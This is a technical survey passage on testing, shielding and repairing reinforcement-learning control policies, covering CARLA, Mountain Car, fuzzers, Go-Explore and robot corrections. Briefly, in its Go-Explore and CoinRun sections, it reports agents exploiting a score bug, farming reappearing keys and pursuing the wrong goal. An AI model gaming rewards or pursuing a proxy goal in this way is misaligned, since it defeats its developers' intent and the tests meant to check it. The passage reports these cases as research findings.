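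A policy that imitates a cautious controller may also become worse at its task. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper limit on the extra cost of the interventions over $H$ steps:

$$\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \epsilon_3 \frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

where $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. They conclude that the cost can grow with the square of $H$. But each step costs at most 1 in their set-up, so the total can't exceed $H + 1$. If $H$ is 100 and all three probabilities are 10%, the formula gives about 515, when the largest possible cost is 101. The formula is correct as an upper limit but says little about the actual loss.

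Their second algorithm tries to reduce this loss by keeping the policy close to the original, $\pi_{\theta_0}$. It takes the safe runs from the basic algorithm and adjusts them to reduce

$$\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_{\theta_0}(x_t) - \pi_\theta(x_t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(x_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t$$

where $\varphi$ is positive in unsafe states. The policy then trains on the adjusted runs.

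In Mountain Car, Zhou and colleagues added a requirement that the car reach the top at a speed of no more than 0.02. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. The basic repair took 89.3 steps and the second algorithm 84.9, so staying close to the original policy avoided most of the extra steps.

Another test used a car on a roundabout in CARLA, with a patch of road where the friction drops to zero. The car's policy had learned from recordings of a person driving at 8 metres per second. The controller had only a simplified model of the car.

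| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no slippery patch | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Basic repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Repair close to the original | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Zhou and colleagues then removed the slippery patch. The car with the basic repair cut across the inner edge of the lane, which it had not done under the original policy, while the other repaired car stayed in its lane. This test is a useful check for regressions, but it covers one roundabout with a fixed starting line. The repair method also needs access to the network's weights.

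### Leaving the safety controller in place

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and keep the controller running as what is called a shield. This can't make the network forget anything, and the developer doesn't need access to its weights. However, the shield has to do its calculations while the agent acts. In CARLA, one check took 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.0003 seconds for the network to choose an action. The car needs a new action every 0.03 seconds, so this shield would have been far too slow for a real car.

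The shield must also look far enough ahead. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop. In that case, blocking only the last action before the collision would not prevent it.

A shield can do harm if its predictions are inaccurate. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) tested a shield on two tasks in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*. An underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a line for 30 seconds, and the Mountain Car had to reach the top within 110 steps. The Mountain Car requirement is particularly hard for a shield because it has to plan all the way to the goal to determine whether an action is acceptable.

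The Mountain Car policy succeeded from 827 of 9,000 starting states and failed from the other 8,173. The shield wrongly intervened in 41.8% of the successes and rescued 3.1% of the failures. If every wrong intervention turned a success into a failure, the shield caused about 346 new failures and fixed about 253, so the policy would have done better without it.

For the underwater vehicle, the shield broke 4.9% of 11,090 successes, or about 543. Lu and colleagues report that it rescued 26.6% of 8,910 failures, which would be about 2,370, but elsewhere in the paper they give the number of rescued states as 471. The shield rescued far more states than it broke if the first figure is right, but fewer if the second is.

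### Adjusting the weights to meet a specification

Lu and colleagues write each task as a formal specification, a precise condition on a whole run. For the underwater vehicle, the condition is that its position $y_t$ satisfies $10 < y_t < 50$ for every $t$ from 0 to 30 seconds. A run's *robustness* is the margin by which it meets the condition. If the vehicle comes closest to a limit at $y = 13$, the robustness is 3. If it strays as far as $y = 8$, the robustness is −2.

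STLGym, a method from 2022, continues training the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using robustness as the reward. It needs a simulator and a specification, but no demonstrations. Nothing in the reward prevents the policy from getting worse on starting states that the training runs don't visit.

To measure what a repair breaks, Lu and colleagues divided the starting states into small regions, 2,000 for the underwater vehicle and 900 for Mountain Car. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the policy succeeds from every state in a region. Such a proof covers infinitely many starting states, which no set of tests can do. But the verifier can fail to prove that a safe region is safe, so a region that loses its proof after a repair may still be safe.

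In Mountain Car, STLGym's best version repaired 23.9% of the failed regions but lost the proof for 89.1% of the verified ones. Two methods that learn from a planner's safe runs repaired at most 6.7% and lost the proof for about 90%. The planner had found a safe run from only 2 of the 8,173 failed states, so these methods had 220 steps to learn from. One of them is a version of Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm, and it may differ from the 2020 original. Lu and colleagues describe that algorithm as minimising the change in weights, but it minimises the change in actions.

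Their own method, ISAR, repairs one region at a time. It makes a small random change to the weights and calculates the score

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s \in \hat S_i} \text{rob}(s, \pi_\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{LK} \sum_{s \in \hat S^{s}} \log \text{rob}(s, \pi_\theta)$$

The first sum is over $K$ sampled starting states in the region that needs repair, and the second is over samples from the $L$ protected regions. The logarithm drops steeply as robustness approaches 0, so changes that bring a protected run close to failure lower the score sharply. ISAR keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. It rejects every change that makes a protected sample fail.

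ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failed regions for the underwater vehicle and lost no proofs. In Mountain Car, it repaired 23.5% or 23.9% (the paper gives both figures) and also lost no proofs. Without the protection for existing proofs, the repair lost 9 proofs for the underwater vehicle but took 27 seconds instead of 1,560. In Mountain Car, it lost 29 proofs but took 15 seconds instead of 360.

During the search, ISAR protects only the sampled states. The guarantee comes from running the verifier again at the end, and a protected region could still fail that check. Verification is also slow, taking an average of 360 seconds per region for the underwater vehicle and 1,975 for Mountain Car, or about 200 and 490 hours of processor time to check all the regions once. These policies had only two hidden layers of at most 32 neurons each. A Mario network that reads 28,224 pixel values would be far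 harder to verify.

### Alternating between violations and retraining

Counterexample-guided repair starts with a search for a run that violates the specification. It retrains the policy to avoid this violation, searches for another and adds it to the list. In general form, the retraining step after $k$ violations is

$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s_i, \pi_\theta(s_i)) \ge 0 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

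where $J$ measures how badly the policy does its task and $c$ is at least 0 when an action counts as safe. In a task with many steps, $c$ is hard to define, because an action may lead to a collision only much later. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, use a safety critic, a second network that estimates the safety of what will follow. Since the critic can be wrong as well, their algorithm repairs both networks together.

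The result is provably safe only if a verifier does the search and the loop ends. If the search relies on tests, the loop may end because the tests missed a failure. If there are infinitely many possible states, the loop may never end, since each round deals with only finitely many of them. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) pairs the policy with a certificate, a function that proves safety if it meets certain conditions in every state. The method monitors both during runs and uses the results to repair them. In experiments, it repaired policies and certificates from an existing learning method, but monitoring a limited number of runs can't show that the conditions hold in every state.

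Kresse and colleagues report results for two repair loops on adaptive cruise control, where a car has to avoid hitting the car in front. In both loops, a verifier found regions where the controller was unsafe and supervised training corrected them, until the controller was provably safe. One loop took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the controller's behaviour. The other, for a different type of network, took 1,760 seconds and changed 48%.

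ReachECO changes individual actions without retraining. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. From the starting states, it calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach at each step. If this set includes a possible violation, ReachECO looks for a different action that keeps all later states safe. If there is no such action, it goes back a step and tries again. Finally, it combines the corrections, resolving conflicts where two of them require different actions in the same cell, and adds them to the controller as a patch that leaves the actions in all other cells unchanged.

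In the cruise control task, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the behaviour. Like the two loops, it was given a specification of the states from which a crash was unavoidable. When the specification listed only a collision as unsafe, and full braking was the only correction available, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13%. Another 200,000 training steps with STLGym didn't make any of its five controllers fully safe, even in tests.

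In a second driving task, Kresse and colleagues ran the original controller 1,000 times and saw no unsafe behaviour, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the controller passed. The tests may have missed a rare failure, or the verifier may have flagged a violation that could not happen, in which case the repair changed actions that were already safe.

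If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, the proof covers every starting state in the specified set, but the method may instead return "unknown". It needs equations for the system's motion, and Kresse and colleagues tested it only on systems with few dimensions. Searching many steps ahead also takes a lot of computation. Some cruise control cases required a search at least 11 steps deep, and 11 possible actions over 11 steps give about 285 billion sequences, so they allowed only full braking in the larger test.

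### Restarting training where the agent chose badly

The 2025 method of Eniser and colleagues uses their comparison of easier and harder states to find bug states, where the agent earns less reward than it should, and starts some training episodes there. It needs no model or proof. It begins with an untrained policy, so it is strictly a training method rather than a repair method.

Before training, a fuzzer creates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states. After every 2% of training, the method tests the current policy on all of them and adds any bug states to a collection. A state that fails repeatedly goes in repeatedly and so comes up more often. Each new episode starts from the collection with probability

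$$p = \alpha (1 - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \left| \frac{r_{i+1} - r_i}{\max_j r_j} \right|$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the rewards of recent episodes and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. For rewards of 80, 100 and 90, the average change $\Delta$ is 0.15 and $p$ is 0.425. When rewards fluctuate more, the agent practises less on bug states. The formula works only for positive rewards. With rewards of −300 and −100, which are plausible early in Lunar Lander, it gives a probability of −0.5.

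Eniser and colleagues compared the new method with ordinary training on six tasks, five times each, and grouped the policies by reward to compare equally good ones. The new method clearly reduced the number of bug states in Lunar Lander and Highway and slightly reduced it in two gridworlds. Results were mixed in a driving task at an intersection and in BipedalWalker. High-reward policies were slightly less common with it than with ordinary training.

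These results probably overstate the benefit, because the method takes its extra starting states from the same pairs that it uses to count bugs.

*AeroRSI* (2026) describes a more direct way to limit the damage from such practice. A drone-navigation policy trained only on corrections tends to pick up patterns from them, such as frequent turns, and repeat them in the rest of the flight. Unlike the Mario repair, the method therefore also trains the policy to keep its current actions in states that need no repair, and from the second round on it trains on some earlier corrections again.

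| Method | What it needs besides the policy | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations near failures | A simulator and successful runs | Nothing beyond the tests passed |
| Learning from a safety controller | A model of the dynamics | Nothing, although runs without interventions are evidence |
| Shield | A model, and time to calculate during use | Safety, if the model is accurate and a safe action always exists |
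| STLGym | A simulator and a specification | Nothing |
| ISAR | A model, a specification and a verifier | Success from every region that passes the final check |
| Counterexample-guided repair | A way to find violations | Safety, if a verifier finds no more of them |
| ReachECO | A model, and a controller made of cells | Safety from all the specified starting states |
| Restarting from bug states | A simulator, and pairs of easier and harder states | Nothing |

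A developer can run Mario but has no equations describing the game, which rules out most of the methods with a guarantee. Restarting training from the boundary states where the agent fails would be easy to add, because the test cases already bring the agent to them. This would require no demonstrations, but the agent would have to discover the safe action by trial and error, which DDQ failed to do on the hardest levels.

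## Larger games, driving simulators and robots

Most of the tests and repairs so far involve tasks that a computer can simulate in a fraction of a second. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison that also includes CARLA, a slow and detailed driving simulator. They gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and ran everything five times. The agents are the ones compared earlier, which failed 1.1% of random tests on Mountain Car, 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% on CARLA. Specifying a test on these tasks takes 2, 15 and 66 numbers, respectively.

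The fuzzers varied 63 of the 66 numbers in CARLA, but only the car's position in Mountain Car. Kang and colleagues kept the car's speed fixed to avoid invalid tests, such as a car standing still at the bottom of the valley. Lin and colleagues consider that start the hardest valid test, so the Mountain Car comparison may leave out some of the most useful tests.

### Which failures counted

Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy passed the same test. These second policies failed 0% of random tests in Mountain Car and BipedalWalker and 2.5% in CARLA. Like the rule of Betten and colleagues, this one discards solvable tests that both policies fail, so it may undercount the failures found by a fuzzer that is good at finding very hard tests.

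The check is weaker in CARLA if chance affects the traffic. Mazouni and Gotlieb found no way to control the simulator's randomness completely, because other vehicles turn in random directions at intersections. If that also applies to the version Kang and colleagues used, the second policy could have passed some tests because the traffic was easier.

The next table shows the average number of tests that each method ran in 12 hours and the number of valid failures it found.

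| Method | Mountain Car: tests | Failures | BipedalWalker: tests | Failures | CARLA: tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |
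| Quality-diversity search | 453,012 | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task. Kang and colleagues used an updated version because the replication had shown that simpler fuzzing worked better than the original density guidance. Random testing came second in Mountain Car and BipedalWalker and fourth in CARLA.

Some of the low figures probably reflect how the fuzzers manage their pools of seeds. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so strictly that they ran out within four hours in Mountain Car and eight in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz also started each of its five BipedalWalker runs with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 failures in each. This looks like a limit in the program, but the limit can't simply be one failure per seed, because CureFuzz found 140 failures from 100 seeds in CARLA.

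### Why guidance pays off more in CARLA

Guidance makes each test more likely to reveal a failure, but it takes time, so fewer tests are run. Compared with random testing, MDPFuzz ran 29% fewer tests in Mountain Car and about 20% fewer in BipedalWalker and CARLA. Its tests were 1.4 times as likely to reveal a failure in Mountain Car, 1.8 times as likely in BipedalWalker and 2.3 times as likely in CARLA. The two effects almost cancelled out in Mountain Car, where MDPFuzz found only 2% more failures than random testing.

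Guiding the choice of tests slows a fuzzer proportionally more when each test is short. Random testing took about 0.07 seconds per test in Mountain Car, 0.1 in BipedalWalker and 18 in CARLA. If a fuzzer takes an extra 0.1 seconds to choose each test, it runs about 60% fewer tests in Mountain Car but only 0.5% fewer in CARLA. A fuzzer that takes longer to choose tests can therefore do badly on the small tasks and still be worth using in a driving simulator.

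Kang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that failures are easy to find in a small space and hard to find in a large one. Their results fit both explanations, because CARLA tests have more dimensions than Mountain Car tests and also take about 260 times as long. The agents and the numbers of seeds differ as well. To isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, a tester could keep the CARLA agent and simulator the same and let the fuzzers change 2 numbers, then 15, then all 63.

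Even the name CARLA doesn't identify a fixed task. Mazouni and Gotlieb's CARLA tests had 406 dimensions.

The CARLA ranking is also uncertain because the results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of about 160 failures for MDPFuzz and 133 for quality-diversity search. With five runs each, quality-diversity search could easily have beaten random testing by luck, and luck could also explain MDPFuzz's lead. G-Model's improvement over random testing was smaller, at 188 failures compared with 157, but more convincing, because its standard deviation was only about 18. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found fewer failures than random testing, so guidance alone is not enough to beat it on a complex task.

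### Many failures of the same kind

Kang and colleagues count two failures as "unique" if they differ in either the starting configuration or the path that follows. A car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions therefore has two unique failures.

To measure variety, they grouped the failures by similarity, once by starting configuration and once by behaviour. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's failures formed an average of 2 groups by behaviour, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many failures as random testing, but they were mostly alike. CureFuzz's failures formed the most groups by starting configuration in CARLA, with 12.

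In BipedalWalker, the failures found by quality-diversity search formed 16.4 groups by behaviour, compared with 15.8 for random testing, 13 for MDPFuzz and 2 for each of the other three methods. The usual form of this grouping method can't return fewer than 2 groups, so a score of 2 could also mean that all the failures were alike. Almost every score in Mountain Car was 2, so the measure is not very informative for that task.

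The methods also found failures from almost entirely different seeds, and Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast fuzzer with one that looks for variety. This is sensible, but the small overlap doesn't prove that the methods have different strengths, because two runs of the same fuzzer might also overlap very little. The study doesn't report that comparison.

### Total failures and the first failure

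The Mountain Car agent of Kang and colleagues fails so often that random testing should find its first failure after about 90 tests, or six seconds. The rest of the 12 hours measures how well a fuzzer exploits areas where it has already seen failures or low reward, which is what MDPFuzz does best. MDPFuzz could therefore succeed here even though Lin and colleagues found that it took longer than random testing to find a first failure in Cart Pole.

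The two studies agree on Mountain Car, and only Lin and colleagues tested Cart Pole. The studies also used different versions of MDPFuzz. Lin and colleagues kept the density guidance on every task except Humanoid, where analysing a single test took about 553 seconds and preparing the 2,000 starting seeds would have taken more than 12 days.

Which method is better can also depend on whether one counts tests or time. In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz found a failure after 96 tests and 4.7 seconds, while Prior Random Testing needed 444 tests but only 2.2 seconds. On a physical robot, where each test takes a lot of time and work, the lower number of tests would matter more.

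### Retraining on the failures

Kang and colleagues then used the failures to retrain the BipedalWalker agent. They left out Mountain Car because it was too simple and CARLA because the training would have taken over a month. For each fuzzer, they filled a replay buffer with 90,000 ordinary steps and 10,000 steps from failed runs, and made each step from a failed run ten times as likely to be drawn. Steps from failed runs therefore made up about 53% of the training data, close to the half that demonstrations made up in the Mario repair. But the Mario demonstrations contained successful actions, while these steps come from failures, so the agent can learn from them that an action is bad without seeing a better one.

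After 50,000 updates, they ran the same fuzzer for another 12 hours from the same seeds. They also tested each retrained agent on 1,000 held-out random configurations, 16 of which the original agent had failed. They report the new failure rate and the share of regressions, so the number of fixed failures can be calculated.

| Source of the failures used for retraining | Change in failures found by the same fuzzer | Held-out failures fixed (of 16) | Regressions | Held-out failures afterwards |
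|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Quality-diversity search | −41.5% | 12 | 15 | 19 |

Every retrained agent passed most of the 16 tests that the original had failed, but failed about as many that the original had passed. None of the net changes is large enough to rule out chance. The agent that improved most against its own fuzzer, with a 41.5% reduction, failed slightly more held-out tests than it had before retraining.

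The failures may have had little to do with this. Some of the agent's passes and failures may be so narrow that any small change to its weights would reverse them. Kang and colleagues could check this by giving the agent the same number of updates on ordinary steps alone. Their study doesn't include such a control, whereas the Mario study uses extended training as one.

Each retrained agent was also tested with the other fuzzers. Only the agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's failures improved against all six methods, by 2.0% to 79.5% according to the table, though the text gives the lower figure as 17.5%. The agent retrained on CureFuzz's failures failed 47.8% more often under random testing, and the one retrained on failures from quality-diversity search failed 30.7% more often under MDPFuzz.

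The 41.5% reduction looks less impressive because agents retrained on failures from random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz all improved more against quality-diversity search, by 51% to 80%, although they had never trained on its failures. Quality-diversity search may have found unusually many failures in the original agent on the run used for comparison, although it found 2,418, compared with an average of 7,330 on the same task in the main experiment. All six starting failure counts are lower than in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why.

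The failures also served as training data for a monitor that warns when a run is about to fail. The monitor looks at 25 steps of observations and actions. It was right at least 93% of the time, even on failures from fuzzers it hadn't trained on, and usually raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe samples. But the failed samples were the last 25 steps before a fall, when the robot may already have been tipping over.

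Even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are failures. A run of 300 steps contains 12 separate stretches of 25 steps. With a false alarm rate of 0.24% per stretch, and if alarms in different stretches are independent, the monitor would go off in about 28 of 1,000 safe runs. The agent fails in only about 16 of 1,000 runs.

### Searching Montezuma's Revenge

The Mario method needs a search that can finish the level, and its depth-first search could become far too slow in a longer game. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a search for games like Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores many rooms and has to collect keys to open doors. The search groups similar screens into cells and saves a simulator state for each cell it reaches. It then repeatedly picks a cell, restores its saved state and explores from there. This lets it return to any saved cell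 at any time, whereas depth-first search has to exhaust a failing branch before it can go back further.

This search averaged 57,439 points on a version of Montezuma's Revenge with no random events, without using game-specific knowledge. A second phase trains a network on the best runs so that it can also play when the game varies. In the published examples, this training failed with one run but succeeded with ten. This supports the Mario study's decision to train on many variations instead of a single reference trace.

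Go-Explore searches much more efficiently with a simulator that can restore a saved state, but it can work without one. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version that trains a policy to return to a chosen cell by playing the game. This takes more steps, but it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, above human performance on both. It used cells designed with knowledge of the games, so these scores aren't comparable with the score of 57,439.

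A successor from March 2026, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), also separates the search from the training of the policy. Its search is guided by uncertainty. The paper includes an example that shows how badly depth-first search can do. In a tree built for the purpose, with one deepest point at depth $D + 1$, depth-first search has to examine on the order of $2^D$ points. The alternative, abbreviated GWTW, moves a group of $B$ searchers down the tree together:

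1. Each searcher moves to a random next point.
2. Searchers that reach a dead end drop out.
3. Copies of randomly chosen survivors bring the group back to $B$.

On this tree, the alternative needs on the order of $D \log(D/\delta)$ steps, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failing to find the deepest point. For $D = 30$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is some multiple of 240, compared with some multiple of a billion. The advantage depends on the tree, and the same paper points out that for any fixed search strategy, someone could construct a tree that defeats it.

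These searches could supply demonstrations for games where depth-first search fails, but they don't automatically supply the safety tests. The Mario search finds boundary states by backing out of failing branches, whereas Go-Explore may jump to a different cell for reasons unrelated to danger. A tester would have to go back through the successful runs and try other actions along the way to find out which ones are fatal.

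High-scoring runs can also be bad demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first Go-Explore search found a bug called the treasure room curse that inflated the score. The researchers removed the affected runs before training. In the 2026 work, some of the best-scoring policies walk back and forth between two rooms and wait for a key to reappear instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. The Mario study avoided part of this problem by keeping only traces that finished the level.

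Language-model agents now use search with saved states too. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets such an agent return to an earlier checkpoint in a long task. Before trying again, the agent writes a short note on the abandoned attempt, for example on which cells of a minefield contained mines. Unlike the Mario search, which records only that a branch failed, this agent also records what might have gone wrong.

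### NetHack: chance and delayed mistakes

NetHack is a dungeon game with a new random map each time, and a full game can last tens of thousands of turns. Replaying a list of actions is almost useless there, so test cases would have to store the game's state, as Betten and colleagues' test cases do.

A search that can restore a saved game before every fight will eventually win them all, even at poor odds, so a successful run may have succeeded through luck. Suppose the run includes ten fights, each with a 50% chance of winning. An agent that copies the run will survive all ten only about once in 1,000 games. To use such a run as a demonstration, the search would have to repeat each decision under different random events and keep the decisions that usually work.

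Mistakes in NetHack can also take a long time to matter. A player who wastes food may starve much later, but would pass a test that ended before then. The short Mario tests don't have this problem, because a bad jump soon kills Mario. Short tests in NetHack could still check how an agent handles immediate dangers, such as a fight at low health.

### CoinRun: new levels and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game, similar to Mario, in the Procgen collection. It generates levels automatically, so a researcher can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. An agent that has memorised its training levels may fail on new ones even if they are no harder. Each Mario agent was trained and tested on a single level, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

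A tester could still search each new CoinRun level for boundary states and put the agent in the dangerous places the search finds. The demonstrations are harder to transfer, and the agent would need demonstrations from many levels to learn something more general.

CoinRun can also reveal a failure that the Mario tests would miss. The agent has to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level, so an agent that has learned to run to the right would earn the same reward as one that has learned to get the coin. When researchers moved the coin in experiments published in 2022, trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

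Such an agent can avoid pits and enemies very well, so it would pass every boundary test, since these check only whether it stays alive. Demonstrations from levels with the coin on the right wouldn't correct it either, because they are consistent with both goals. The tester needs levels where the coin is somewhere else, and an oracle that checks whether the agent reaches the coin.

The altered Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) apply a similar idea.

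### Writing programs that correct a robot

Recent robot studies collect corrective demonstrations where a policy fails, as the Mario repair does. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repairs a vision-language-action model, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write a program that completes the task, rather than searching through lists of actions.

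The robot policy first runs 50 times per task in simulation. The language model searches each failed run for the moment when it started to go wrong, which may be well before the visible failure. For example, a robot may drop a pot because it gripped the handle badly earlier. The simulator returns to that moment, and the language model writes a program to finish the task from there. The program can observe the scene as it runs, so it can adapt when an object has moved. The language model tests the program on one failure, then on two more, and then on the rest of the group, revising it when it fails.

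The policy then trains on the successful corrections and its own successful runs. During evaluation, it acts without help from the language model.

| Tasks | Original policy | Trained on its own successes | Trained with corrections as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| RoboCasa (three tasks) | 0% | Not possible | 30.0% |

The middle column is a control, and it shows that more training on successful runs explains only part of the improvement. In RoboCasa, the original policy had no successes to train on. On two of these tasks, the programs averaged 139 successful runs in 400 attempts, while the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO produced none and so, like DDQ on the hardest Mario levels, had no successes to learn from.

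The improvement on LIBERO-10 was uneven. Teng and colleagues list the kinds of failure on three of its ten tasks. When the robot had to put two moka pots on a stove, the listed failures fell from 74% of runs to 8%. On the other two tasks, they fell from 14% to 2% and from 6% to 0%. If the lists include every failure, these three tasks account for the entire 8.4-point increase in the average. The other seven would have had no net improvement, although the robot still failed about 16% of the time on them. Regressions might have cancelled some improvements on those seven tasks, but we can't tell from the averages.

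The corrections needed a surprising amount of processing. In a separate experiment on LIBERO, a policy that trained on the programs' unprocessed runs succeeded 0% of the time. These runs were smooth and repetitive, so the policy had seen few examples of how to recover from a small error. Teng and colleagues therefore ran the programs again with random disturbances added to the arm's movements. Before clipping, the disturbance at step $t$ is

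$$\eta_t = \rho\,\eta_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise and $\rho = 0.85$. Each disturbance carries over into the next few steps, which pushes the arm off course instead of making it tremble. This raised the success rate to 81%. Removing frames where the robot hardly moved raised it to 89%, and removing runs that were too unlike the original policy's behaviour raised it to 95%.

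The Mario demonstrations already varied because a genetic algorithm had created them. A correction can therefore finish the task without being a good demonstration, so checking only for completion would not have revealed the problem.

All of these results come from simulation. On a physical robot, someone would have to reset the scene and replay the run up to the mistake before trying each correction.

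### Corrections on real robots

*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the replay by correcting the robot during the run. The method starts with a policy for the whole task and a library of short skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer, all learned from human demonstrations. A small network takes the scene and the policy's next 16 actions as input and predicts whether those actions will lead to a failure. If it predicts a failure, the policy stops and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses a skill to take over. Once Gemini judges that the skill has solved the problem, the policy resumes.

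The policy then trains on its original demonstrations and on all the corrections collected so far:

$$\mathcal{D}_{k+1} = \mathcal{D}_0 \cup \bigcup_{j=0}^{k} \mathcal{R}_j$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_0$ contains the original demonstrations and $\mathcal{R}_j$ the corrections from round $j$. Only the skills' successful actions go into $\mathcal{R}_j$, so the policy doesn't learn to repeat the mistakes that came before them. The improved policy collects the next round and often gets further into the task, where new difficulties arise. The second repair on Mario Level 3 also needed data from a part of the level beyond the original failures, but in that case a person had to notice the problem.

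Rui and colleagues tested the method on stacking three cubes, putting tape in a drawer, preparing coffee and sweeping blocks with a small broom. The final policies acted without the skills or the language model. For coffee and sweeping, the table gives the average share of the task completed before the first mistake.

| Task | Corrections from skills | Extra human demonstrations | Skills run in order | Reinforcement learning |
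|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Drawer | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Coffee | 71% | 46% | 39% | 16% |
| Sweeping | 84% | 63% | 55% | 20% |

The drawer policy had failed all 20 of its first attempts, and after one round of corrections it succeeded 7 times.

The extra human demonstrations provide a comparison that the Mario study lacks. They show the whole task and have the same total length as the corrections, so they test whether data from near the failures helps more than the same amount of ordinary data. It did in the coffee and sweeping tasks, but the differences in stacking (one run) and the drawer task (two runs) could easily be due to chance. Rui and colleagues trained each method only once per task. They also report the best of the last three evaluations for every method except the skills run in order, which they evaluated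 once, so the comparison with that method is slightly unfair.

The failure predictor was right 71% to 83% of the time, and Gemini correctly judged whether a task was complete 90% to 95% of the time, so some failed corrections may have entered the training data. A skill solved the problem in 70% to 77% of cases, from which Rui and colleagues calculate that it would succeed within three attempts at least 97% of the time. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is unlikely if the same skill faces the same awkwardly placed object each time.

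Part of the human work can carry over to new tasks. A skill trained on only 10 demonstrations of picking up a sponge succeeded 5% of the time. Training it first on 150 demonstrations with cubes raised its success rate to 70%. People still had to reset the scene between runs.

Both robot studies measure only whether the robot completes its task or how far it gets. Teng and colleagues list collisions with the rim of a basket among the reasons runs failed, but they don't count all collisions. A robot could knock over a cup or press too hard on a drawer and still count as successful. To show that corrections make a robot safer, the researchers would have to record such events in every run, including successful runs and runs where the robot is trying out a correction.
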